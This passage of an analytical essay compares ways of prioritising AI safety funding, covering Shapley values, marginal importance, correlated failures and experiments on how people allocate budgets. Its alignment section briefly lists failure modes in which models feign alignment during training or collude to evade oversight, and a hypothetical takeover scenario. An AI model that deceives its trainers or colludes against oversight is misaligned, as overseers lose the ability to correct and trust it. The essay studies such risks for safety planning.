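Epidemiologists have a close equivalent, the average attributable fraction, which Eide and Gefeller proposed in 1995. It is calculated by removing exposures one at a time, recording the further share of cases that each removal prevents, and averaging each exposure's share over all possible orders of removal. For the 40,000 workers who inhaled a dust, a solvent, both or neither, the ordinary attributable fractions were 80% each. Removing either substance first prevents 80% of the cases, and then removing the other prevents no more, so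 the average fractions are 40% each and add up to the 80% of cases that were preventable.

This removes the double counting, but the solvent's 40% share of the 200 cases is 80, and no campaign against the solvent would prevent exactly 80 cases. The average is a reasonable way to divide responsibility between two suppliers of the substances, but the factory's safety officer needs to know whether the dust is still there, because that affects how many cases a campaign against the solvent would prevent.

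### Should people try to maximise their own share?

Sempere also argues that people should use Shapley values to choose what to do. In one example, the two donors whose joint project produces 15 units of good could each instead give $1,000 to a separate project that produces 10. If each expects the other to support the joint project, each sees a counterfactual impact of 15 from joining and 10 from funding a separate project. They both join, and the world gets 15 units instead of 20. If they compare Shapley values, each gets credit for 7.5 units from the joint project and 10 from a separate one, so they both fund separate projects.

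In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit criticized a simpler way of sharing credit, which he called the share-of-the-total view. On this view, each person who helps produce a benefit gets credit for an equal part of it. In one of his cases, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. I could be one of the four, or I could go elsewhere and save 10 other people alone, in which case a fifth person would take my place. My share of the miners' rescue would be 25 lives, more than the 10 I could save alone, so on this view I should help rescue the miners. But 110 people would survive if I went elsewhere, and only 100 if I helped with the miners.

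In Parfit's second rescue case there is no fifth person, so the 100 will die unless I join, and I could save 50 others by going elsewhere. My share of the 100 would again be 25, so on this view I should go elsewhere, even though 50 more people would die than if I joined. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, uses this case against people who still share out credit this way.

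The Shapley value can avoid this result if the calculation includes what I could do alone. If none, one or two of the others are present, the joint rescue is impossible, so I add 50 lives by saving the 50 alone. If all three are present, I add 100 by joining or 50 by leaving. My average over the four cases is 62.5 if I join and 50 if I leave, so I should join. However, my decision changes only the number for the fourth case, which is how many people actually survive, and I could have compared 100 with 50 without calculating any shares.

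People can each correctly compare what will happen under their own options and still make a poor choice together, as Sempere's two donors do. Suppose each of the four rescuers could save 50 people alone, and each correctly expects the other three to join the joint rescue no matter what. Joining then saves 100 people and leaving saves 50, so all four join and save 100 people when they could have saved 200. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* therefore concludes too quickly that one should simply compare what will happen under each option, and that every apparent counterexample disappears on careful inspection.

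Parfit also listed ignoring the effects of sets of acts as a mistake. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither shooter made a difference, though together they killed him. Research funders can make the same mistake. Suppose one foundation considers alignment and expects governance to fail, while another considers governance and expects alignment to fail. In the scenario of the unused safe method, each calculates that success in its own area would remove no risk. Neither funds the work, and 3 points of risk remain that they could have removed together. To avoid this, they need to compare v for the pair with v for each area alone. How to divide the 3 points between the two areas is a separate question.

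### The three vaccine teams

The same dispute arises over Covid vaccines. Manheim objects in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* that the AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Moderna vaccines each look almost worthless if one takes the other two for granted. If each team had an independent 50% chance of success, each would have a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. Those chances add up to only 37.5%, although the chance of getting at least one vaccine is 87.5%. The Shapley value credits each team with a third of 87.5%, about 29%.

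A commenter on the post replied with an example in which a vaccine is worth 8 units and each team costs 2:

| Teams | Chance of a vaccine | Expected benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The third team adds 1 unit of benefit and costs 2, so it would be better to stop at one or two teams. But with three possible teams, each has a Shapley value of 1/3 after costs, so all three go ahead if each decides based on whether its own share is positive.

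Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, answered that each team should compare its Shapley value per unit of cost with other uses of the money. Before costs, each team's share is 7/3, or about 1.17 per unit spent. This test is stricter, but it still overstates the value of funding the third team, which adds only 0.5 per unit. A funder who could get 1 per unit elsewhere would wrongly choose the third team.

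The disagreement is partly about whether other people's decisions are already settled. If one of Sempere's donors has irrevocably paid for the joint project, the other should complete it and produce 15 units instead of 10. Manheim accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that Shapley values apply only while the others' decisions are still "live". With one live decision-maker, the Shapley value equals counterfactual impact. But Manheim thinks large funders are wrong to treat others' decisions as settled, because everyone will give again next year. For example, when the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates whether its grants displace money from the Global Fund, the Global Fund may be watching GiveWell too.

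After commenters objected, Manheim agreed that Shapley values were the wrong tool for deciding what to fund. He still found it unhelpful to tell people to model counterfactuals better, since this amounts to telling them to get the correct answer. That complaint is fair, but Shapley values don't supply the missing information. You can't predict how the Global Fund will respond to a grant by averaging over imaginary orderings of the contributors.

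### Who counts as a contributor

A Shapley value also depends on the list of contributors. Suppose a bus driver accidentally drives off a cliff, and Superman catches the bus and carries the passengers to their destination early. Superman couldn't have done this without a falling bus, so if both are on the list, the driver gets half the credit for the early arrival. Most people would leave the driver off, but the formula has no rule for deciding who belongs on the list.

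One could restrict the list of those who receive credit to people who share a goal, or to those whose decisions might change in response to one's own. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* illustrates the difficulty with the example of a courier who delivers life-saving medicine for $100. If credit goes only to people, paying a human courier counts for half as much as paying a robot, because the human shares the credit, although the patient survives either way.

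The choice of contributors can change how research areas compare with one another, as well as the size of their shares. Suppose we add universities to the running example, on the grounds that no area could succeed without the researchers they train. Universities are then necessary in every row, and the shares become:

| | Original shares | With universities |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | | 11.3 |
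| Alignment | 8.5 | 4.0 |
| Governance | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| Misuse prevention | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Cooperative AI | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Alignment's share was about 1.2 times governance's and is now 1.4 times. Governance loses more because its share depends on rows where either area is enough. In the race, universities get 4 of the 6 points, and alignment and governance get 1 each. In the takeover, universities get only half of alignment's 4 points. A funder who divided money by these shares would move some from governance to alignment, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI risk. Splitting or merging the areas themselves can have similar effects.

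Long lists of contributors also make good work look expensive. In another of Sempere's examples, saving a life takes a charity, an evaluator that recommends it, a philosopher who popularises giving, and a donor with $5,000. If all four are necessary, the donor gets credit for a quarter of a life, so the donor's cost per life saved is $20,000. Sempere defends the $20,000 figure by supposing that each of the four spends $5,000 and that saving another life would mean paying for all four steps again. That makes sense if the steps must be repeated, but if the evaluator has already published its recommendation and the philosopher has already written the book, the next life costs $5,000.

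### The information a Shapley value needs

Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, are more sympathetic to the Shapley value but doubt that anyone can calculate it where it would matter most. They focus on "lumpy" benefits, which arrive all at once when an effort reaches a certain size. In their simplest example, two farmers can together move a rock that neither can move alone. Although they are equally good workers, the first to arrive adds nothing and the second adds everything. A farmer who judged future workers by what the first one added would never hire anybody. The Shapley value gives each of the two farmers half the credit.

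This works because the farmer knows the job takes two people. Côté and Steuwer contrast it with foot-binding in China, which lasted a thousand years and then disappeared within a generation once a large enough minority gave it up. Campaigners against such a practice don't know beforehand how large the minority must be. To calculate Shapley values, they would need to know what many untried combinations of effort would achieve, and evidence from one country may not apply to another.

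AI safety research could well be lumpy too. A treaty may do little until the last major power signs it, and a partly successful alignment method may fail in the systems that matter. The running example avoids the problem by treating success as all or nothing. If each of the four areas could have any of ten levels of success, there would be 10,000 combinations to estimate instead of 16.

Other methods have the same information problem, however. The farmer has to know that two people can move the rock and one can't before she decides to hire two. Once she knows what each number of workers would achieve, she doesn't need the Shapley value to decide how many to hire, though she might use it to decide how to split their pay.

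### Matching the rule to the decision

*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* attacks the philosopher Leif Wenar for arguing that a donor who pays for a bed net doesn't deserve all the credit for saving a boy from malaria, since the boy's mother chose to use it. A reader of the post made a similar distinction, pointing out that Wenar was discussing how to share credit, while Parfit's cases concern what to do. Both can be right, because the boy would have died without the donation, but the donor would still be wrong to claim the whole achievement.

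The Shapley value has a clear advantage over first-in and last-in contributions for sharing credit because its shares add up to the total risk removed. If all four areas succeed, they remove 20 points of risk, so a prize fund that promises $1 million per point should pay out $20 million. Paying each area for its first-in contribution would cost $28 million. Paying for last-in contributions would cost $12 million and leave cooperative AI with nothing. Paying each area its Shapley value would cost exactly $20 million.

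The fund should calculate the shares only after it knows which areas have succeeded. If alignment and governance succeed and the other two fail, the total is 18 points. Alignment still gets 8.5, but governance gets 9.5, because it no longer shares credit for the conflict scenario with cooperative AI or for the stolen model scenario with misuse prevention. Governance now ranks above alignment, although the averting table is the same.

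Shapley values can also divide blame. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of a harmful AI model, when one copy would have done all the damage. Each can truthfully say the harm would have happened anyway. The Shapley value assigns each a tenth of the blame, and penalizing them on that basis seems better than letting all ten go free.

A foundation planning a whole budget, or several funders who can coordinate, should use v directly to compare the combinations of areas they could support. The Shapley value can mislead a single donor who can't influence anyone else, because it weights every order of success equally. It gives the same weight to alignment succeeding before governance as after it, however likely governance is to succeed. If governance has a 5% chance of success, success in alignment would remove 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 7 = 9.85 points on average. If governance has a 95%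 chance, the figure is 7.15. Alignment's Shapley value of 8.5 is the right estimate only if governance is as likely to succeed as to fail.

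## Choosing where the next dollar should go

A grant can make a research area slightly more likely to succeed. A donor therefore needs to know, for each area, how much a small increase in its chance of success would reduce total risk and how much that increase would cost.

### Success chances

Let a, g, c and m be the chances of success for alignment, governance, cooperative AI and misuse prevention at current levels of effort. Assume for now that the areas succeed or fail independently.

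In the averting table, only alignment can avert the takeover, so it removes 4a points there on average. The race ends in catastrophe only if alignment and governance both fail, which has a probability of (1 − a)(1 − g). The catastrophe with the unused safe method doesn't happen if both succeed, which has a probability of ag. The other rows work the same way, so the total is

risk removed = 4a + 6[1 − (1 − a)(1 − g)] + 3[1 − (1 − c)(1 − g)] + 2m + 2[1 − (1 − m)(1 − g)] + 3ag

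Suppose alignment and misuse prevention each have a 50% chance of success, governance has a 20% chance and cooperative AI has a 10% chance. These figures, like the rest of the running example, are hypothetical.

| World type | Points | Chance of averting it | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 4 | 50% | 2.00 |
| Race | 6 | 60% | 3.60 |
| Conflict | 3 | 28% | 0.84 |
| Pandemic | 2 | 50% | 1.00 |
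| Stolen model | 2 | 60% | 1.20 |
| Unused safe method | 3 | 10% | 0.30 |
| Total | 20 | | 8.94 |

Present effort thus lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20% to about 11%.

### What one more percentage point is worth

An area's marginal importance is how fast total risk falls as its success chance rises. To find it for alignment, collect the terms that contain a:

4a + 6a(1 − g) + 3ag = a(10 − 3g)

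Alignment's marginal importance is therefore 10 − 3g, which is the partial derivative of the formula with respect to a. The same step gives the other three:

| Area | Marginal importance | At present chances |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 10 − 3g | 9.4 |
| Governance | 11 − 3a − 3c − 2m | 8.2 |
| Cooperative AI | 3(1 − g) | 2.4 |
| Misuse prevention | 4 − 2g | 3.6 |

The 9.4 means that raising alignment's chance of success by one percentage point would lower total risk by 0.094 points. This measure ranges from an area's last-in contribution (7 for alignment), when the other areas are certain to succeed, to its first-in contribution (10 for alignment), when they are certain to fail.

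Engineers call the same quantity Birnbaum importance, after the statistician who proposed it in 1969. In his lecture slides *Component Importance*, Rausand shows that it also equals the probability that a part is critical, meaning that the system works if the part works and fails if it doesn't. Alignment is always critical in the takeover scenario, critical in the race scenario only if governance fails, and critical in the unused safe method scenario only if governance succeeds. Weighting each scenario's points by the probability that alignment is critical gives 4 + 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 9.4. About half the benefit of funding alignment therefore comes from protection against a race that governments fail to restrain.

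An area's marginal importance doesn't depend on its own success chance. If alignment's chance rose from 50% to 90%, each additional percentage point would still remove 0.094 points of risk, though only 10 would be left to gain. Rausand calls the total gain from making a part perfect its improvement potential, which is 4.7 points for alignment (9.4 × 0.5) and 6.6 for governance (8.2 × 0.8).

Since nobody can make a part perfect, he also defines a credible improvement potential, which counts gains only up to the best level anyone could realistically reach. If a generous budget could raise alignment to 65% but governance only to 30%, their credible potentials would be 1.4 and 0.8 points. Governance has more room for improvement, but in this case a donor could achieve more in alignment.

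People often advise strengthening the weakest link, but whether that is right depends on how the parts combine. In Rausand's examples, the least reliable part matters most if the system needs every part, and the most reliable part matters most if any one part is enough. The running example contains both cases:

| | Extra percentage point for alignment (now 50%) | Extra percentage point for governance (now 20%) |
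|---|---|---|
| Race (either suffices) | 0.048 | 0.030 |
| Unused safe method (both needed) | 0.006 | 0.015 |

In the race scenario, more success in alignment helps whenever governance fails, which is 80% of the time, while more success in governance helps only when alignment fails, which is 50% of the time. In the scenario where a safe method goes unused, both are needed and governance is more often lacking, so improving governance is worth more.

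### The Shapley value as an average

An area's Shapley value is its marginal importance averaged as every area's chance of success rises together from 0 to 1. To see why, suppose each area succeeds at a random moment during the same hour. Every order is then equally likely, so an area's Shapley value is the average risk it removes when it succeeds. If it succeeds a quarter of the way through the hour, each of the others has a 25% chance of having already succeeded, so the risk it removes is, on average, its marginal importance with all success chances at 25%. The same reasoning applies at every other point in the hour, and the area is equally likely to succeed at any of them, so its Shapley value is the average over the whole hour.

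The game theorist Guillermo Owen published this result in 1972. Marichal and Mathonet (2012), in *Computing system signatures through reliability functions*, use it to calculate an engineering measure from the 1970s, the probability that a given part's failure is the one that brings the system down. If the parts have independent lifetimes with the same distribution, this probability is the part's Shapley value. For alignment, the average is

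∫₀¹ (10 − 3x) dx = 10 − 1.5 = 8.5

The table shows what goes into the averages:

| All success chances at | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 10 | 9.7 | 9.4 | 8.5 | 7 | 8.5 |
| Governance | 11 | 10.2 | 9.4 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Misuse prevention | 4 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

If every area has the same chance, governance has the highest marginal importance when that chance is below 20%, and alignment does when it is above 20%. Alignment has the highest Shapley value because four fifths of the range from 0 to 100% lies above 20%. A pessimist who thinks every area has about a 10% chance should disregard most of that range.

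The average can be even less informative for a part that matters only in special circumstances. Marichal and Mathonet analyse a network with two separate routes and a link between them, which lets traffic cross over if the first half of one route and the second half of the other are broken. If every other part works with probability x, the link is critical with probability 2x²(1 − x)². This is 12.5% when x is 50%, and 1.6% when x is 10% or 90%. The link's Shapley value is 1/15, or 6.7%, which is about half the first figure and four times the second.

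### Adding the cost

Suppose that another $10 million would raise the four success chances by the amounts in this table:

| Area | Marginal importance | Gain in success chance | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 9.4 | 0.2 percentage points | 0.0188 points |
| Governance | 8.2 | 0.3 percentage points | 0.0246 points |
| Cooperative AI | 2.4 | 1.0 percentage point | 0.0240 points |
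| Misuse prevention | 3.6 | 0.4 percentage points | 0.0144 points |

Governance ranks first, with a risk reduction equivalent to about a 1 in 4,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe. Cooperative AI is a close second, well ahead of alignment, because the same money raises its chance of success five times as much. This more than offsets its marginal importance, which is only a quarter of alignment's. Its Shapley value is also much lower, at 1.5 compared with 8.5 for alignment.

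Effective altruists often compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. In one common version, importance is the good done by solving a given share of a problem, tractability is the share solved by a given percentage increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percentage increase that a given sum represents. Their product is the good done by that sum. Suppose alignment now receives $500 million a year and cooperative AI $20 million:

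| | Alignment | Cooperative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Importance: fall in risk per percentage point of success chance | 0.094 | 0.024 |
| Tractability: percentage points gained per 1% more funding | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Neglectedness: increase in funding from $10 million | 2% | 50% |
| Fall in risk from $10 million | 0.0188 | 0.0240 |

Alignment is four times as important and five times as tractable, but cooperative AI is 25 times as neglected.

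Overlap can distort this calculation in two ways. People may mistake an area's involvement for its importance, which would give governance 14 points instead of 8.2. They may also judge neglectedness by counting only the people working in that area. If new treaties raised governance's success chance from 20% to 60%, cooperative AI's marginal importance would halve, from 2.4 to 1.2, even though no one new had started working on it, because governance work would be more likely to prevent the same conflict.

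Even counting how much work goes into each area is hard. *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen* (2026) reports an unsuccessful search for a quantitative record of how much time people spend on each kind of AI safety work, and proposes a public database listing each intervention, how many people work on it, and for how long. The database would help measure neglectedness, but it wouldn't help estimate how much success an extra $10 million would buy. In the running example, a 3% error in that estimate is enough to reverse the ranking of governance and cooperative AI.

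The first $10 million in an area usually achieves more than the tenth, because funders choose the most promising projects first. If the next $10 million for governance would add 0.29 percentage points instead of 0.3, it would remove 0.0238 points of risk. Cooperative AI would then be slightly better, at 0.0239. (Its own figure has also dropped a little, because governance is now more likely to succeed.)

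Without diminishing returns, the donor should give everything to governance. Funding governance doesn't lower its own marginal importance, but it does lower that of the other three areas. With diminishing returns, it's better to spread the money. Suppose each further $10 million in an area buys 10% less than the last. Here is what four ways of dividing $100 million would achieve:

| Division of $100 million | Fall in total risk |
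|---|---|
| Each $10 million to whichever area then removes most risk | 0.20 points |
| Equal amounts to all four areas | 0.19 points |
| In proportion to Shapley values | 0.18 points |
| Everything to governance | 0.16 points |

The best division gives $40 million each to governance and cooperative AI, $20 million to alignment, and nothing to misuse prevention. Dividing the money by Shapley value achieves about a tenth less, which is worse than even an equal split. These results depend on the invented costs, but a Shapley value never measures what money can buy.

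### When successes and failures coincide

Research areas are unlikely to succeed or fail independently. If AI advances much faster than expected, alignment researchers and governments will both run out of time. A visible accident could bring both money and attention. But if people become confident that researchers have solved alignment, governments might see no need to regulate.

Keep alignment's success chance at 50% and governance's at 20%, and change only how often they succeed together:

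| | Both succeed | Race averted | Unused safe method averted | Points removed in these two rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance succeeds only where alignment does | 20% | 50% | 20% | 3.6 |
| Independent | 10% | 60% | 10% | 3.9 |
| They never succeed together | 0% | 70% | 0% | 4.2 |

In the race, governance adds nothing if it succeeds only where alignment has already succeeded, but with the unused safe method, governance helps only in those futures. It's therefore better for successes to fall in different futures if either is enough, and in the same futures if both are needed. A donor who only wants to minimise the probability of catastrophe has no general reason to prefer bets that pay off at different times, as investors usually do because they want steadier returns. In the running example, the race has twice as many points as the unused safe method, so overall it does more harm than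 good if the successes coincide.

Rausand warns that the derivative doesn't reliably measure importance when parts depend on one another, because their individual chances of success don't determine how often the system works. A donor therefore also needs to consider in which futures the extra successes would occur. Suppose a grant makes governance succeed in more of the futures where alignment fails, perhaps by giving governments the power to halt development when safety research is going badly. Governance's marginal importance is then 9.7, and $10 million removes 0.0291 points of risk. If the grant instead pays for enforcing standards that depend on alignment research, the extra successes may all occur where alignment succeeds. The marginal importance is then 6.7, and the same $10 million removes 0.0201 points, less than cooperative AI's 0.0240. A reasonable disagreement about correlation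 can therefore change which area comes first.

Safety engineers worry about correlation because they rely on several barriers that each seldom fail. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, divides the failure of two barriers into a common cause that defeats both and separate failures that happen to coincide. If q is the probability of the common cause, and q₁ and q₂ are the barriers' failure probabilities without it, then

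probability that both fail = q + (1 − q) × q₁ × q₂

If q₁ and q₂ are both 1%, independent barriers fail together once in 10,000 times. Adding a 0.1% chance of a common cause that defeats both makes joint failure 11 times as likely.

The effect is much smaller when the barriers often fail anyway. Suppose very fast AI progress makes alignment and governance both fail in 30% of futures, and they are independent in the rest. If alignment's overall chance of success is still 50% and governance's is still 20%, the chance of averting the race falls from 60% to about 56%, while the chance of averting the unused safe method rises from 10% to 14%. Correlation should therefore worry optimists most. Someone who thinks several areas are each 99% likely to succeed, and concludes that catastrophe is almost impossible, is relying heavily on independence.

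### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

The same question arises within alignment, where developers hope to combine several imperfect techniques. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing, where safety requires only one to work. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together.

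They examined seven techniques for seven failure modes, which they define as conditions with a non-negligible chance of making a technique fail:

- Cost: developers can't or won't accept the expense or loss of performance.
- Capability jumps: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves very suddenly.
- Deception: models start pretending to be aligned early in training.
- Collusion: AI systems help one another to evade oversight.
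- Emergent misalignment: narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- Hard evaluation: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Bad generalisation: a model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the better ones | Jumps, deception, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, generalisation |
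| AI feedback | An AI system does the rating, following written principles | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same six |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue before a human judge | Jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
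| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost; jumps and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the results | Cost, generalisation |

The three cheapest techniques, at the top of the table, have almost the same weaknesses, so combining them offers less protection than combining three techniques with different weaknesses would. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better because they share only one weakness, bad generalisation. That weakness affects every technique except Scientist AI, and Dung and Mai consider it one of the most urgent research topics.

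They also conclude that funders should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances to one that fails less often. Suppose an existing technique fails 20% of the time. A new one that fails 10% of the time, but only when the existing one does, lowers the combined failure rate to 10%. A new one that fails 40% of the time, but independently of the existing one, lowers it to 8%.

The analysis is too rough to provide numbers for such a calculation. Dung and Mai call it exploratory and based on a limited selection of techniques and failure modes. They assess whether a weakness exists but not how probable it is, so two techniques with the same entries could still fail on different occasions. They also don't know whether debate and representation engineering can work together in one system. Some entries are debatable even by their own account. Their table marks iterated amplification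 as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that AI systems working on separate subtasks may be prone to both.

They leave out monitoring, safety tests and governance, which they expect to be useful partly because these work so differently. Their results therefore help mainly in estimating how much a grant would raise a, and are of little use for estimating how often alignment and governance fail together. One important connection between the two is that Scientist AI and iterated amplification both fail if developers won't bear the cost, as in the row for the unused safe method. Research on them is worth more if governments are likely to pay for expensive safe systems or require companies to use them.

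### Surviving every threat

When several techniques address the same threat, a single success can be enough. But if there are several independent threats, humanity must survive them all, so the survival chances multiply, as in the earlier example with chances of 4% and 40%. Elga and colleagues also worked out the best way to divide a budget among independent threats.

Let s be the chance of surviving one threat and r the amount by which each extra dollar raises it. One dollar multiplies the overall survival chance by (s + r)/s, or 1 + r/s, so the next dollar should go to the threat with the lowest s/r. Elga and colleagues call this ratio complacency, because the higher it is, the less urgent the threat. Each dollar spent on a threat raises its ratio by 1. The best plan is therefore to fund the threat with the lowest ratio until its ratio matches the next lowest, then split the money equally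 between those two until they match another.

Suppose a donor has $100 million and faces three threats:

| Threat | Chance of survival | Gain if it receives all $100 million | Ratio s/r | Best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20 percentage points | $100 million | $75 million |
| B | 45% | 30 percentage points | $150 million | $25 million |
| C | 90% | 5 percentage points | $1,800 million | Nothing |

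The first $50 million goes to threat A, which brings A's ratio up to B's. A and B share the rest. Overall survival rises from 8.1% to 16.5%. It would rise to only 13.4% with an equal split among the three threats, and to 13.5% if all the money went to B, where it buys the most percentage points.

People didn't follow this rule in two experiments with a total of 2,072 American participants. Elga and colleagues summarised the participants' choices with a simple model that had one weight for the chance of survival and another for how much money would help. In the first experiment, people gave the effect of money about 80% of the weight that the best allocations would require, but gave the chance of survival only about 27%. They favoured the threats that humanity was less likely to survive, but much less strongly than they should have.

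In the second experiment, explaining the problem differently didn't help people allocate the money better. One group saw how much the money would raise each chance of survival, instead of how much it would lower each risk. Another group also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply each chance of survival, which is the information the rule requires. The factors may have confused people, since 59% of that group failed an attention check, compared with about a third of the other participants.

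The participants were members of the public, and the experiments assumed that returns never diminish. The risks were also extreme. The paper's sample problem gave the three disasters probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, leaving humanity less than a 0.1% chance of survival. Elga accepts that the effect is modest when the risks are small. Even if the chances of surviving two disasters are 80% and 99%, a small improvement to the lower one is worth only about 24% more than the same improvement to the higher one. Uncertainty about what a grant will achieve is usually much larger than that.

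The effect is almost absent from the running example because the averting table leaves out futures with two separate threats, which are very rare there. Someone who puts the total risk at 90% would need to include many such futures, and the ratio rule could be important for that person.

### Do people focus too much on the worst threat?

*The Worst-First Heuristic* (Lewis, Feiler and Adner, 2022) seems to show the opposite mistake. It reports nine experiments with 3,653 people on situations in which success depends on meeting two independent requirements. Suppose one has a 20% chance of being met and the other 40%, so the chance of success is 8%. Raising the first to 35% or the second to 70% would increase the chance of success to 14%, so a rational person should be indifferent between them, but most people preferred to improve the less likely requirement.

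In the first experiment, participants could improve their odds of winning a small bonus by typing "ab" over and over. They agreed to type 59% of the time to improve the weaker link, but only 49% of the time for an equally valuable improvement to the stronger one. They still favoured the weaker link when improving the stronger one would have helped their odds more. In another study, 87% of 67 managers preferred to help the team that was less likely to finish its part of a self-driving car. Lewis and colleagues suggest that policymakers might likewise neglect threats to humanity that seem less severe but are easier to reduce.

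The findings that people give the worst threat too little and too much can both be right, because the experiments use different standards. Lewis and colleagues made the improvement to the weaker link smaller so that the two options were equally good, and any consistent preference for the weaker link therefore counted as a bias. In the budget experiments, the best plan often put most of the money into one or two threats, so people who only mildly favored the worst threat gave it too little.

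The same person could make both mistakes. Suppose a donor with $100 million spends $50 million on threat A, $30 million on B and $20 million on C. The donor favours A, the worst threat, but gives it $25 million too little. The donor then has to choose between raising the chance of surviving A from 20% to 30% and raising the chance of surviving B from 45% to 67.5%. Either improvement would multiply overall survival by 1.5, but the donor chooses A because it is the threat they worry about most.

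A preference for balance might also explain both results, since dividing money evenly would spread a budget too widely and evening out the probabilities would mean improving the lower one. Lewis and colleagues think people focus on the weaker link because they see it as the main problem, but they can't completely rule out this preference. Participants' attentiveness also mattered, as those who failed the comprehension checks often preferred the stronger link, apparently because its improvement was a bigger number.

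Applied to research areas, both sets of experiments cover only cases where everything must go right. A funder who automatically supports the area with the lowest chance of success may be right in the scenario of the unused safe method but wrong in the race scenario, where strengthening the more promising area is worth more.

Participants favored the weaker link less when the experiments focused on the overall result of each improvement. Telling them how each improvement would change their overall chance of winning reduced the preference from about 10 percentage points to 5. When Lewis and colleagues instead described the two results as complete lotteries and asked which one people wanted to enter, the share choosing the option with the better weak link fell from 64% to 50%, as expected if people were indifferent. This supports the proposal by Elga and colleagues to show decision-makers whole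 budgets with the total risk under each. A foundation could compare the four divisions of $100 million above in the same way, without first asking which area is most important.

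## Testing whether the answer depends on how things were carved up

Anyone who compares research areas has to draw boundaries between scenarios and between areas. A carving is a choice of these boundaries. People who agree about every possible future can still choose different carvings, so it's worth checking whether a ranking would stay the same under another reasonable carving. Scenarios and areas need separate checks because redrawing scenarios affects the results differently from redrawing areas.

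### Filing each future under one cause

Suppose we classify each catastrophe in the running example by what the AI system did. The takeover, the race and the unused safe method all end with a misaligned system, so misalignment gets 4 + 6 + 3 = 13 of the 20 points. The pandemic and the stolen model count as misuse, and the conflict between well-behaved systems has its own heading. Governance gets no points, because a missing law isn't something an AI system does.

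A second person starts by asking whether rules could have helped. Rules could have helped in the race, the conflict, the stolen model and the unused safe method, so governance gets 14 points. That leaves only the takeover for alignment and only the pandemic for misuse prevention.

| | Filed by what the AI did | Filed by whether rules could have helped | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 65% | 20% | 42.5% |
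| Governance | 0% | 70% | 35% |
| Misuse prevention | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Cooperative AI | 15% | 0% | 7.5% |

Both people accept every row of the averting table, and each has a complete list with no overlaps that adds up to 100%. But governance ranks last for one and first for the other.

These two filing rules give the most extreme results possible, because an area's share is lowest when it gets only the rows in which no other area appears, and highest when it gets every row in which it appears. The Shapley values are exactly halfway between the two results because the two people file every shared row under opposite areas, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Someone with only a list of main causes can do a rough check by filing the same futures again with the opposite priority. If an area's share moves from 0% to 70%, neither figure measures its importance.

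### Splitting and merging scenarios

An averting table is much less sensitive to how people divide the scenarios. Suppose we split the race into a race between companies (4 points) and a race between states (2 points), and either alignment or governance would still avert each of them. Alignment gets 2 points from the first and 1 from the second, the same 3 points as before. Splitting the race into a hundred parts wouldn't change this either, because Shapley values for separate rows add up. First-in and last-in contributions are also sums over rows, so they stay the same.

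Merging rows is equally harmless if the same areas would avert them in the same way. Otherwise it can greatly distort how credit is divided. In the original table, alignment's Shapley value is 8.5 and governance's is 7. Suppose an analyst merges the takeover and the race into one 10-point entry. If the analyst records alignment as the only remedy, alignment's value becomes 11.5 and governance's becomes 4. If the analyst records that either area would suffice, the values become 6.5 and 9.

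It therefore makes sense to keep dividing a scenario until each part is a single world type. Dividing it further makes no difference to the calculation, as long as the probabilities of the parts add up to the probability of the whole.

### Splitting governance in two

Dividing a research area is riskier. If a funder lists domestic rules and international agreements as separate areas, the effect on the shares depends on how the two work together.

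If domestic rules and international agreements could each do everything that governance did in the original table, then either of them, or alignment, could avert the race. Each of the three areas gets 2 of the 6 points, so the two kinds of governance together get 4 instead of 3. They also get 2 points for the conflict and 1.33 for the stolen model. They get only 1 of the 3 points for the unused safe method, because alignment is indispensable there and each kind of governance can replace the other. Their total is 8.33.

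If governance works only when domestic rules and international agreements both succeed, its total falls to 5.67. Alignment then gets 4 of the 6 points for the race, because it can avert the catastrophe alone and neither kind of governance can.

| | One governance area | Two, either suffices | Two, both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance in total | 7 | 8.33 | 5.67 |
| Alignment | 8.5 | 8 | 9 |
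| Misuse prevention | 3 | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| Cooperative AI | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |

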